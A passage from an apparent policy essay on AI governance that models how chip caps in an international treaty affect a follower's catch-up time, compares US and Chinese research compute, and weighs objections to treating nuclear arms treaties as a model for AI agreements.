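A cap on chips would also keep the response time from shrinking. It shrinks in the model because the pause stops research but not the growth of compute. If a treaty froze the number of chips as well, the follower would need as long to catch up in the third year as on the first day. Cutting the number of chips would give the leader only a little more time. Gan finds that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Under the square-root rule, slowing it that much would require cutting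 the follower's research compute by about 44 percent.

China may already be closer to the United States than the follower is to the leader in the main example, where the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace. The square-root rule, applied to Epoch AI's estimates of national compute, would put China's research at about 37 percent of the American pace. In Gan's closest cases, cooperation ends in month 8.0 when the follower's pace is 27 percent of the leader's, and in month 2.5 when it is 42 percent. Total national compute is a rough guide to research compute, but the main example is probably too optimistic for these two countries.

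### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many scholars doubt that nuclear treaties are a good model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and summarises critics' objections to this approach. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are one class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that private companies do much of the AI research, and that AI is hard to detect and is changing quickly and unpredictably.

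A large cut in AI compute would be more expensive than a warhead cut because it would take away services that people and businesses pay for. Obama's proposed warhead cut would have saved money without taking anything from the public.

Russian missile makers lobbied for new weapons, but governments own the nuclear warheads. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few American companies. To tighten a limit on compute, the US government would have to order those companies to give up chips that earn them money, and it could expect lawsuits and demands for compensation.

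AI can advance faster than governments negotiate treaties. START took nine years to negotiate. If algorithms improved only threefold each year for that long, one chip at the end of the talks would do the work of almost 20,000 at the start. A treaty would need rules for lowering its own limits, because negotiating each reduction separately would take too long.

Hatz replies that comparing two different technologies can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. One example in the review is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the proposal because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn that a rival is unlikely to consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's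 advantage.

Equal percentage cuts in compute would do exactly that, leaving the United States with about seven times as much as China.
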